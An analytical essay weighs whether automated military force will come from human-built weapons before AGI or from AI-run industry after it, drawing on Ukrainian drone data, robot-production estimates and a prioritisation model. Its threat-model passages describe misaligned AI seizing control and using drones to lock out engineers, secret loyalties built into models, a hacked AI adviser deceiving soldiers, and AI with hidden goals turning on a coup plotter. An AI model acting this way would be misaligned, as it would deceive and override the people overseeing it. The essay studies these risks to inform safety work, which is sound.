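# How the likely order of routes to automated military force should shape AI safety priorities

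## What are the two routes to automated force, and what depends on their order?

Automated force consists of weapons, robots and drones that can coerce people without soldiers' cooperation. Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) worry about it because a large enough automated force could let an AI system, or a small group of people using one, seize a country against the will of nearly everyone in it. Such a force could come about in two ways. People might build and field it themselves, in the ordinary course of arming a state, before AI can do most human work. Or AI might reach that level first, then run the factories and mass-produce robots and weapons. People who follow the field closely disagree about which will happen first. The order affects which safety measures deserve effort now, because a measure that targets armies' weapons programmes may do little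 about a robot factory, and vice versa.

### Why seizing power has needed other people's help

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a few people might use AI to take over a state, points out that even dictators rely on others. They need soldiers to supply force, civil servants to carry out decisions, and a broad workforce to sustain the state. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall or leak, and workers can strike. This dependence does not reliably prevent coups. More than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions that kept the rest of the army from intervening. In mature democracies, however, soldiers rarely attempt one. According to Forethought, this is because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so a plotter would have to recruit many people, any of whom might reveal the plot.

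Machines could remove this check by replacing the people who might refuse orders. The particular danger is singular loyalty, where an AI workforce obeys one person or small group above the law. Forethought gives the example of an army that buys AI-controlled robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority when they conflict. The robots would then carry out some illegal orders. Designers could instead train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, but commanders may be reluctant to buy weapons that might disobey them.

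A few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power, so an army could pose a serious risk before it was fully automated. But automating even part of an army takes more than replacing the people who fire the weapons. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, note that physical weapons still depend on fuel, ammunition and maintenance. If a drone fleet has no human gunners but still relies on human mechanics, the mechanics could refuse to service it.

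### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost, including controlling any machines it is given. Such a system could, for example, manage a drone factory, ordering parts, planning shifts and steering robot arms as well as a skilled crew, for less than the crew's wages. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, defines it as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, tries to avoid the term in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, partly because people already argue about whether existing models qualify. Under any of these definitions,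 AGI in a data centre with no robots to control has no physical force, and years could pass before it has any.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Its operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, according to an Anews overview of the debate over "killer robots". One example is a drone that a soldier launches over a stretch of road and that dives on the first vehicle to match a stored profile. A drone whose pilot chooses every target from a screen is not an autonomous weapon, however advanced it is, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

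Automated force is a different category, defined by whose cooperation the force requires. The drone over the road falls outside it if its user still needs soldiers to transport, arm and launch it. A thousand unarmed robots that surround a parliament and let nobody in would count, even if none of them met the definition of a weapon.

Takeover means the seizure of lasting control over a state or the world by misaligned AI systems, which have goals their developers did not intend. For example, the AI systems running a country's power stations and drones might stop accepting instructions and use the drones to keep engineers away from the controls for good. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a person or small group who rely on AI in place of human supporters. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president with privileged access to the best hacking AI breaks into the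 army's robots, disables some of them and uses the rest to impose martial law. The post announcing the report *AI-enabled coups* describes the two dangers as similar in structure and comparable in importance, with coups the more neglected. A coup could also lead to a takeover if the plotter unknowingly relied on AI with hidden goals of its own, which might then seize power from the plotter.

### The two routes and the range between them

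On the pre-AGI route, dangerous automated force comes from weapons that people design, build and field before AGI. On the post-AGI route, it comes from robots and weapons that AGI labour mass-produces. The two routes are ends of a range, and the middle column below describes one plausible stage between them.

| | Pre-AGI route | AI directs human workers | Post-AGI route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the force | Arms companies and militaries, with human staff | People who follow AI designs and instructions | Robots in factories that AI runs |
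| Who controls it | A military chain of command, unless someone subverts it | Whoever directs the AI and owns the plants | Whoever the AI obeys, or the AI itself |
| What limits its size | Defence budgets and skilled labour | The number of workers and the output of each | Materials, energy and the speed at which factories can multiply |
| What people can still refuse | Design, assembly, supply, repair and orders | Physical work, less of which needs rare skills | Eventually nothing |

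The pre-AGI route builds on military systems that already exist. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists aerial drones, surface vessels, submarines and battlefield coordination platforms among the deployed systems that contain AI. AI still accounts for only about 1% of the US defence budget, according to Rodriguez's summary of an interview with Paul Scharre, who studies military AI, though spending is a poor measure of how many weapons can act alone. Anyone who wanted to turn such weapons on their own state would also have to get them away from the chain of command. Forethought describes three ways to do this: a command structure that gives one leader's orders undue weight, a secret loyalty that a developer has built in, and hacking.

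The post-AGI route depends on an industrial explosion, meaning accelerating growth of physical production once robots can build more robots and factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes how a whole set of factories makes parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the set can reproduce without human labour. No individual robot needs to copy itself. The usual measure of speed is doubling time, which is how long a quantity such as yearly robot output takes to double. In what it labels a rough research note, Forethought tentatively estimates that the first doubling of the robot population would take about a year, compared with six years for the most recent one. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate plausible growth from factory construction times and the supply of components.

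This route ends in self-sufficient AI, which has enough machines and infrastructure to maintain and expand itself without human labour. Cotra's test is whether the AI systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra says AI will more likely than not reach this point within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years and a median of fifty years. Cotra also imagines a later point at which human participation would only lower output. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that every country would by then rely on an entirely automated military, and that takeover would be "trivial" for AI systems that wanted it.

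The distinction between the routes differs from another one in Forethought's coup report, between weapons that a state has already deployed and weapons that someone builds in secret. Forethought expects millions of AI researchers to speed up military technology and so push armies into buying autonomous systems. If AGI-run factories then produced those systems, the force would belong to the post-AGI route, even though generals had ordered them openly.

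Between the two ends, AGI with few robots could still design weapons, plan factories and instruct human workers in real time through cameras and earpieces. Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold: roughly double from more productive workers, triple from better-run firms, and double again from office workers who move into manual jobs. People could still refuse, but their refusal would matter less, because a worker who follows an earpiece is easier to replace than a specialist who leaves a weapons plant today with years of know-how. Cotra and Lee disagree about how many willing people such an economy would need. Cotra suggests that thousands might fill the gaps around millions of robots. Lee estimates tens of millions for a society that AI runs through human workers. He doubts that thousands would be enough even with many robots, because somebody has to be at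 the mine in Chile when the machine there can't do a task.

Civilian robots do not fit neatly into this scheme. Companies may sell millions of them for use in homes and warehouses before AGI exists, but the robots would become a force only when something capable took control of them. Vermeer and colleagues warn that a single software update could be enough to make them embody an adversary.

Some seizures of power would need no automated force. Forethought imagines a head of state who uses AI to win elections, watch the population and prosecute opponents selectively, until he can dissolve the legislature without meaningful resistance. In another scenario, officers hack the AI adviser that most of the army consults and have it report that a coup has already succeeded, so human soldiers fall into line. Misaligned AI might also gain control through cyber attack or bargaining, and Cotra thinks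 it plausible that AI could hold on to power while still depending on people for key physical tasks. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit, without any distinct seizure of power. Controls on robots and weapons would do little to prevent any of these outcomes.

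### Four efforts and a limited budget

Money, expertise and political attention are scarce, and at least four efforts have a claim on them.

The longest-running effort is the campaign for limits on autonomous weapons. Its main forum is the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus. Anews reports that states there have agreed to keep talking through 2028 but have not settled whether the result will be binding. The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict all others.

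Rules for the robot industry would instead apply to civilian machines. Vermeer and colleagues favour designing robots for safety from the start, steering design towards specialised machines, mandating levels of security, and banning combinations of capabilities that are too risky. Monitoring production would mean watching factories and supply chains for a buildout that could become a military force. Forethought usefully proposes that this oversight depend on what machinery could produce, regardless of its intended use. Securing the period right after AGI would mean protecting the most capable AI systems from theft and tampering, checking them for secret loyalties, and ensuring that several independent groups can see and stop what those systems are doing.

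These efforts call for different people, such as disarmament diplomats and robot-security engineers, and the order of the routes changes what each can achieve. Suppose that every major power signs and obeys a ban on weapons that attack people without human approval. If the danger would otherwise have come from armies' existing arsenals, the ban removes the weapons that a plotter or a misaligned AI would have hijacked, so a coup needs soldiers again. The ban may not help if the danger comes from AI-run industry. Forethought gives the example of a company that has come to own a vast number of factories and versatile robots. Its chief executive, facing a forced break-up by the state, has the factories turn out an army of tiny drones. There may be no weapon for the ban to forbid until the executive gives that order, and by then the executive has no reason to respect the ban.

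By contrast, a rule that stopped commercial factories from converting quickly to weapons production could hold back the executive, but it would do little to restrain a general who already had enough lawfully purchased weapons. Both examples are deliberately extreme, and a ban could indirectly affect later production, for instance by slowing the military research that production would draw on.

### A gap between two literatures

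Research on military AI and research on AI takeover are both relevant to this choice, but neither has concentrated on it. According to Dubber and Lazar, military AI ethicists have focused on lethal autonomous weapons and on questions such as who is responsible when a machine kills unlawfully. Diplomats likewise debate whether weapons can distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, as the laws of war require. Those questions matter, but a robot army that followed every targeting rule abroad could still be under one person's control at home.

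Takeover research has mostly looked at the AI systems themselves, which is a separate question from where those systems would get their machines. Chin and colleagues find that discussions of losing control of AI typically concern sufficiently capable, misaligned systems, and often define the problem as a failure to constrain what those systems do. The recommendations follow from that framing. For example, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) urge governments and developers to protect model weights (the files that contain a trained AI system), build safety cultures and adopt secure designs.

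Forethought's work is among the exceptions. Vermeer and colleagues also connect robots with AGI, but they explicitly exclude robots that an adversary state might build for its own wars. Dubber and Lazar survey the two fields briefly, in support of a different concern, autonomous cyber weapons. They regard a physical weapon that escapes human control as closer to an industrial accident than to a catastrophe, because it soon lacks fuel, ammunition and maintenance. That reasoning is sound as long as people run the supply chain, but factories under AI control could provide all three.

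## Which route is likely to produce enough force for a takeover first?

Suppose that, without AGI, the weapons people design and build would provide enough force for a takeover in year P. Suppose also that AGI arrives in year A, and that AI-run industry then needs D years to build enough force of its own. The pre-AGI route comes first if P is earlier than A, and the post-AGI route comes first if P is later than A + D. If P falls between A and A + D, AGI would already be helping to design and make weapons by the time armies had enough force for a takeover, so that force would come from both routes.

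The answer also depends on how much force a takeover needs. A demanding threshold would require enough force to hold a country even if its soldiers, mechanics and factory workers all refused to help. A plotter with some willing helpers could manage with less.

### Military drones and ground robots in 2026

The war in Ukraine offers the best public evidence of how many military robots people can build without AGI. In July, President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed that Ukraine produces 10 million drones a year and set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported a lower figure, with about seven million drones of all types planned for 2026, up from 2.2 million in 2024 (cited in UA.News, *Ukraine Will Produce Hundreds of Neptune Missiles and Seven Million Drones*). Yegor Firsov, a serviceman and former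 member of parliament, expects eight to nine million first-person-view (FPV) drones alone, which are small aircraft that pilots steer through an onboard camera (UA.News, *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*, 2026).

These numbers differ by millions, and most come from Ukrainian officials or soldiers, who have an interest in making their country look strong. But even the lowest implies that output has more than tripled in two years. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) also reports that the ministry's drone orders have grown 5.5-fold, and deliveries to it almost 3.7-fold, compared with the same months of last year. The headline describes this as growth in production, but the figures cover only one buyer, and total production may have grown at a different rate.

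*Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, attributes 95% of battlefield strikes to drones. But yearly output is a poor guide to the size of the arsenal, because a strike drone usually destroys itself when it hits. Ten million drones a year is about 27,000 a day, and that supply would stop soon after workers left the factories.

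Ground robots are much rarer. In April the ministry planned to contract for 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than double the 2025 total, according to Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25,000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026). By July it had contracted for just over 22,000, but only some thousands had reached combat units, according to Censor.NET's *Since beginning of year, more than 22,000 ground-based robotic systems* (2026). The great majority are for carrying supplies, followed by engineering robots and then combat robots. Units are using them more each month, from about 9,000 missions in March to 16,600 in June. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports over 25,000 for August, but that total includes combat missions, while the June figure covers only supply and evacuation.

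Other countries are investing too, at very different scales. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia plans to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike (Kyiv Independent, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). The United States committed a little over $115 million to ground robots in 2026 (UNITED24 Media, *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*, 2026).

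### How much these machines still depend on people

Most of the drones used in Ukraine still need a pilot. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, found no system on the battlefield there that finds, selects and attacks targets by itself, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). In 2024 Ukraine's armed forces bought their first 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of that year's production. Those drones used AI only for specific tasks, such as recognising a vehicle or steering the last stretch of a flight.

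Autonomy has spread fastest in that last stretch. With terminal guidance, software keeps a drone on course for its target after jamming has cut the radio link to the pilot. CSIS found that this raises the hit rate of FPV drones from 10–20% to 70–80%, The Decoder reports, so one or two drones can do what used to take eight or nine. One company mass-produces a navigation module for $50 to $100.

Ukraine has since tested the technology on moving targets. A drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving vehicle from more than 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six of seven companies passed by hitting the target at least twice in three attempts, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) ("The drone finds and destroys the target itself"). Hits with AI terminal guidance have also risen tenfold since January, though they could still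 be a small share of all strikes if they rose from a small base.

Whether such a drone is an autonomous weapon depends on who picks the target. If the pilot marks a truck and the software only chases it, a person has approved the attack. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* goes further and describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, where it searches for and identifies a target without contact with the operator. That drone would meet the definition. Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Already without an operator"), quotes a user who says the AI can spot a target a kilometre away that he can't see himself. CSIS found no full autonomy, but that finding may therefore be out of date, at least for some units.

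Still, the expert in UNN doesn't expect operators to disappear in the short or medium term. If a drone flies 200 kilometres alone, an error could endanger friendly troops or civilians. An army therefore has good reason to keep a person in charge of such a flight even when the software usually works.

Operators are also only some of the people involved. Ground robots have begun to replace the soldiers who carry supplies, and Fedorov's stated goal as minister was for robots to do all frontline logistics. Censor.NET's *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026) reports that the robots haul loads of 200 to 300 kilograms under fire, but that the army still needs trained operators and certified its first schools for them only last year. The ministry's totals cover robots and missions but not the people who charge batteries, replace motors and attach explosives,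 so it is unclear how much human labour each mission requires. UA.News lists a shortage of factory workers among the main obstacles to making more weapons.

The drone fleets of 2026 are therefore far from the demanding threshold. If the operators, mechanics and arms workers all refused to help, most of the drones would not take off.

### Paul Scharre's forecast

Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks it "might take several decades" before war moves too fast for people to control. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he compares this to the slow arrival of self-driving cars. Carmakers added cruise control, then lane keeping, then automatic braking, and armies are likewise automating one task at a time. Since at least the 1980s, warships have had air defences that can fire automatically when missiles arrive too fast for a crew to respond.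 He expects machine control to spread from this narrow use until swarms of thousands of drones face each other along a whole front, with people watching like coaches from the sidelines.

Armies tend to be conservative about automation because they can't be sure what works until they fight, and American officers put a high value on human judgement. But an army whose enemy reacts faster may feel forced to give machines decisions that it would rather keep.

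His forecast is a specialist's informed judgement and isn't based on a model. He gave it in October 2025, before Ukraine's tests of terminal guidance, and a long war could speed up development. The forecast also concerns a different threshold from having enough force for a takeover. A swarm could outpace its commanders and still depend on human mechanics, while a much slower force might be enough to seize a capital.

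Scharre also says that the dramatic change is more in command and control (the ability to coordinate thousands of machines) than in the machines themselves. AGI could supply that ability, so "several decades" is best read as an estimate of P, the date in a world without AGI. If AGI arrived early, it could run fleets that people had already built, and the wait would be shorter.

### How many robots people could build

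*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, by Denain and Rivière of the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates the yearly rate of robot production that the world could reach by the end of 2030. It starts with what factories made in 2025 and assumes that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, which causes a huge jump in demand. In this scenario, human engineers, managers and workers run the whole effort.

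| Robot type | 2025 output | Recent doubling time | Yearly rate by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million as a central estimate |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

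These projections combine two methods. The first measures how much past emergencies accelerated production. For example, US fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the cases that Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Applied to robots, that increase suggests production of 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. The second method is based on how long factories take to build and which parts would run short, and gives the lower numbers in the table.

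Humanoid robot output has doubled every six months, but from a tiny base. The robots can't yet do much useful work, so most buyers want them for research or marketing. Tens of millions would probably sell only if the software became far better, which may take something close to AGI. Armies that have watched the war in Ukraine are already eager to buy drones. Countries could therefore build hundreds of millions of drones without AGI, but they would still need people to supply and repair them.

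### How fast AI-run industry could grow

Forethought divides the industrial explosion into three stages. AI first directs human workers, and robots then gradually replace them. In the last stage, nanotechnology, very small machines assemble a wide range of structures. Physical growth starts later than growth in AI's cognitive abilities because data on physical work is expensive to collect and factories take longer to build than AI systems do to train.

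The estimate that the robot population would first double in about a year is based on two rough calculations. One compares the value of physical capital with the value it produces each year. In 2022, US manufacturing produced about $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of buildings and equipment, so the capital would take about two years to produce its own value. Factories that ran day and night under very capable AI management could be faster, which lowers the estimate to a year or less.

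The other calculation assumes a humanoid robot that can do any manual job. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. The robot could work three times as many hours and be twice as productive, doing $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes existing factory space, and rapid growth would require building new factories quickly, which is expensive. After adjusting for this and for cheap AI labour, Forethought again gets about a year or less, though it trusts this method less than the first. An appendix to the same note gives a looser figure of "a few years", which probably reflects the uncertainty better.

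Growth could then accelerate. As factories gain experience, robots get cheaper to make, and Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. The shortest possible doubling time might be days or weeks, by analogy with fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which need about six weeks. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings in Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* These speeds are speculative, but they hardly affect the order of the routes, because a force large enough for a takeover would exist long before industry reached them.

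### Damon Binder's calculation

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed growth estimate. It uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining it uses. Companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry holds. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and war planners later used it to study how quickly industry could mobilise.

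Binder replaces human labour in these tables with robots and computer chips, which are themselves products that the economy can make. He then applies a result by the mathematician John von Neumann on how fast an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces. A version with a single product shows the logic:

g = (1 − a) / b − d

As an illustration, suppose that production uses up half of its own output (a = 0.5), that each unit of yearly output needs 0.625 units of capital (b = 0.625), and that a tenth of the capital wears out each year (d = 0.1). Then the yearly growth rate g is (1 − a) / b − d = 0.5 / 0.625 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the doubling time is about 0.69 / g, or almost exactly one year. Binder does the equivalent calculation for 402 industries with data from 2017, the most recent available, and finds that physical output would double roughly every year.

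Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of its output and spends most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. Extra factories would be pointless without extra workers to staff them, but robots remove that limit. If the automated economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Even with construction delays, the doubling time would be well under two years, though switching from fossil fuels to solar and nuclear power would bring it closer to two.

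The yearly doubling applies to an economy that is already automated. Growth would be slower in the first years. Binder models the transition with a simplified version of the tables. Investors would compete for scarce machine tools and construction workers, and prices of physical goods would rise. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would go from near zero to tens of millions within a few years, while total economic output would take several years to double.

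The calculation assumes no new technology and no superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work). This is cautious in one respect, because production methods designed for robots would probably be faster than methods designed for people in 2017. But the calculation also assumes that AI able to do human cognitive work can operate machines well enough to do every physical job in the chain. Binder argues that it can, because people have used remote-controlled manipulators for skilled work since the 1940s. If he is wrong, we can infer little from the growth rate in the tables about when the growth would start.

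### Estimates of a billion robots a year

Some estimates are about a hundred times higher. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd bases his on car production, which is about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total. If a robot weighs 80 kilograms and converted car factories are half as efficient per kilogram, they could make roughly a billion robots a year. Todd thinks the conversion might take less than five years. Without it, growing from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years if the number doubled every year, though he guesses that superintelligence could speed up production two- to tenfold.

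The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has guessed that annual production could reach a billion humanoids within about a year of superintelligence, if AI directed every stage and governments removed the usual obstacles. Those assumptions are extreme, and he called his figures wild guesses. If people ran the effort with wartime urgency, he suggested it would take about five years.

| Estimate | Who runs production | Main basis | Result |
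|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | People | Past emergencies, factories and parts | 5–10 million humanoids a year plausible about three years after demand jumps |
| Binder | AI and robots | US data on 402 industries | Tens of millions of robots within a few years, later a doubling of all output about every year |
| Forethought | AI and robots | Returns on capital and robot wages | First doubling of the robot population in about a year |
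| Todd | People, perhaps with AI's help | Weight of car production | A billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years |
| Kokotajlo | Superintelligence | Personal guess | A billion humanoids a year in about one year |

These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. A doubling time describes how fast an industry grows once it exists, while a total after three years also depends heavily on the industry's starting size. If the number of humanoids starts at sixteen thousand and doubles every year, it reaches about half a million after five years. To reach ten million in that time, robot makers would have to expand production much faster at the beginning by taking over factories, workers and suppliers from other industries. The studies also disagree about how easily they could do this. Todd's method assumes that the capacity to make a kilogram of car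 can be converted to make half a kilogram of robot, but a humanoid has far more joints than a car, and Denain and Rivière expect a shortage of precision parts for those joints.

The two most careful studies both imply production in the millions or low tens of millions within a few years of robots becoming useful, even though one assumes people are in charge and the other assumes AI is. That would be more machines than any army has soldiers, so only a fraction would have to be suitable for coercion. On these estimates, D would be about three to six years if useful robots arrived with AGI. The billion-robot estimates would shorten D, but they depend on an untested conversion rate or on superintelligence.

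### The disagreement between Cotra and Lee

All these growth estimates assume robots that work well. Cotra and Lee disagree in large part over whether such robots would follow soon after AGI. They are debating when AI will be self-sufficient, which is a later milestone than having enough force for a takeover. It still gives an outer limit, because once AI needs no people, they can't stop it by refusing to help. Cotra's estimate for self-sufficient AI is ten years, while Lee's median is fifty, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

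Cotra suspects today's humanoid robots are of little use because their software is poor. If so, better AI would make existing robots productive very quickly, and companies would have a reason to build many more. Lee thinks the hardware is inadequate too. Human hands have dense touch sensors and fine control, and they heal. A robot whose elbow motor fails after a week is uneconomic however good its software is. Even after a prototype can do everything a person can, Lee would expect it to take 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable copies.

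Lee has himself overestimated how quickly robots would spread. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled Starship robots delivered lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but most pavements still have no robots. Self-driving cars also took years to go from software that handled 99% of situations to software good enough for a taxi service.

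These cases are good evidence that physical products spread slowly when people do the engineering and profits are thin. They are weaker evidence about a world with AGI, where engineering labour would be abundant and a robot that replaced factory workers could quickly pay for itself. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would do so in six weeks if it replaced people who cost $30 an hour. He also finds that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow an automated economy. A robot that wears out ten times as fast costs roughly ten times as much per year of work, so poor durability alone might not prevent rapid growth if other robots could do the repairs.

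Lee's point about tacit knowledge is harder to answer. He suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left behind only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies would train AI on this knowledge because chip production is so profitable, and that more intelligent systems could work out the rest by trial and error. That seems plausible for chips, but it is less clear for the many obscure suppliers on which chip factories depend, where automation is less profitable.

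A few tasks that only people can do would matter much more for control than for growth. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. That is a minor obstacle to growth, but those workers could still stop the factories by walking out. An industrial explosion could therefore be well under way before its owner, or the AI that ran it, no longer needed human cooperation.

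Lee also accepts that AI might be able to run a society through willing human workers a decade or more before robots can do everything. He doesn't think people would put up with it, and he hopes they wouldn't. If enough of them did, AI could direct the production of weapons long before anyone had built a good enough robot hand.

Both say they would watch the number of humanoids, and Lee would also track their cost and ease of repair. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would persuade him that self-sufficient AI might come relatively soon. The six-month doubling that Denain and Rivière found doesn't yet meet that test, since so few of the robots do useful work.

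### How a late AGI could reverse the order

The date of AGI matters because the later it arrives, the more time weapons programmes have. Binder writes that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and he doesn't consider current systems close to it despite their rapid progress. In the debate, Cotra recalls a post in which Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if, within ten years, AI had the cognitive abilities for self-sufficiency but not enough robot bodies to use them. So the optimist and the sceptic about robots may disagree less about when AGI will arrive (A) than about the delay that follows (D).

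The table below gives rough numbers for the possibilities. Scharre's "several decades" is taken to mean two to four decades from 2025, which places P between 2045 and 2065. D is either five years, in line with Binder's transition, or twenty, the upper end of Lee's estimate for the spread of good robots.

| AGI arrives | Delay | AI-built force | Likely order if P is between 2045 and 2065 |
|---|---|---|---|
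| 2030 | 5 years | 2035 | Post-AGI route first by at least ten years |
| 2030 | 20 years | 2050 | Post-AGI route or a mixture |
| 2050 | 5 years | 2055 | Any order possible |
| 2050 | 20 years | 2070 | Pre-AGI route or a mixture |

If AGI arrives early and good robots follow quickly, the post-AGI route produces enough force first by a wide margin, and even a large error in Scharre's forecast wouldn't change that. If AGI arrives in 2050, armies have 25 years to develop terminal guidance into swarms, and the order could easily reverse. If AGI arrives early but good robots follow slowly, as Lee describes, the order is less clear, because AI would spend many years improving human-run weapons programmes before it had factories of its own.

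The dates aren't independent, however. If AGI is late because AI progress has stalled, weapons automation would slow too, though probably by less. A drone that recognises a tank and steers towards it needs only narrow abilities, and Ukraine can already buy the necessary module for the price of a meal for two. Swarms that respond intelligently to an enemy would be harder to build. But over several decades, armies could accumulate very large stocks of simple autonomous weapons even if AI never became able to plan a campaign.

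### How the threshold changes the answer

The evidence favours the post-AGI route as the first to produce a force that needs no human cooperation, even if AGI arrives fairly late. Machines that could make ammunition, diagnose faults and replace broken parts without people would have to handle much the same range of work as AGI. Without AGI, armies could automate the shooting and much of the transport by 2050 and still depend on people for production and repairs. Stockpiles weaken this argument a little, since a fleet with a few months of spares and ammunition might outlast a strike by its mechanics.

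The case is weaker for a lower threshold. A coup with a few battalions of loyal operators and mechanics would need machines only to replace the other soldiers who might have refused. Terminal guidance already moves armies in this direction. If one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine, the same pilots can hit at least four times as many targets, so a plotter needs to recruit fewer pilots. Drones also make it dangerous to gather in large numbers. Firsov says that Russian assault groups used to have dozens of people and now often have only a few.

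Machines under human control can also take prisoners. In the summer of 2025, operators from a Ukrainian assault brigade captured a fortified Russian position in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots, according to Military Times. The Russian soldiers held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender, and drones guided them into captivity. A lightly armed garrison in a capital might surrender to such a force too. But the soldiers in Kharkiv faced an army with many other weapons behind its robots, and no one has shown that drones and ground robots alone could control a city for months.

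A lower threshold would bring both routes forward. AI-directed human labour could multiply weapons production before robots replaced any workers, so D might shrink from several years to one or two. But P could shrink by decades, because the drones, guidance modules and many of the trained operators already exist. If a few battalions of willing people are enough, the pre-AGI route could come first even if AGI arrives in the early 2030s.

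## How does the order of routes change what a safety effort is worth?

Most safety efforts work better against some routes than others, so an effort's value depends on how much of the danger comes from each route.

A useful comparison of safety efforts needs both the size of each risk and how much an effort would reduce it. The usual advice is to start with the biggest risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites ISO 31000, a risk management standard that advises ranking risks by likelihood and impact, then dividing effort in proportion to expected harm. This is a reasonable start, but nobody may know how to reduce a particular big risk.

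### A simple model with invented inputs

The model below scores an effort by multiplying each route's share of the total risk by the fraction of that route's risk the effort would remove, and then adding up the results:

value = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + s₃f₃

Here s is a route's share of the total risk, and f is the fraction of that route's risk that the effort removes. The total risk includes both takeover by misaligned AI and AI-enabled coups. The three routes are the pre-AGI route, the post-AGI route, and takeover without automated force, for example through cyber attack or a rigged legal process. A score of 0.05 means the effort removes 5% of the total risk.

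None of the inputs in this illustration comes from data. Suppose that the three efforts below would reduce risk as follows:

| Effort | Pre-AGI risk removed | Post-AGI risk removed | Risk without automated force removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons limits | 20% | 3% | 0% |
| Production monitoring | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Securing AI systems | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The 3% is a spillover, meaning a side effect on a route that the effort doesn't target, such as slower military research.

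Now suppose the pre-AGI route accounts for 10% of the risk, the post-AGI route for 50%, and takeover without automated force for 40%. Weapons limits then score 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.03 = 0.02 + 0.015 = 0.035. The table compares this case with the opposite order, in which the first two shares are swapped.

| Effort | Shares of 10, 50 and 40% | Shares of 50, 10 and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons limits | 0.035 | 0.103 |
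| Production monitoring | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Securing AI systems | 0.10 | 0.10 |

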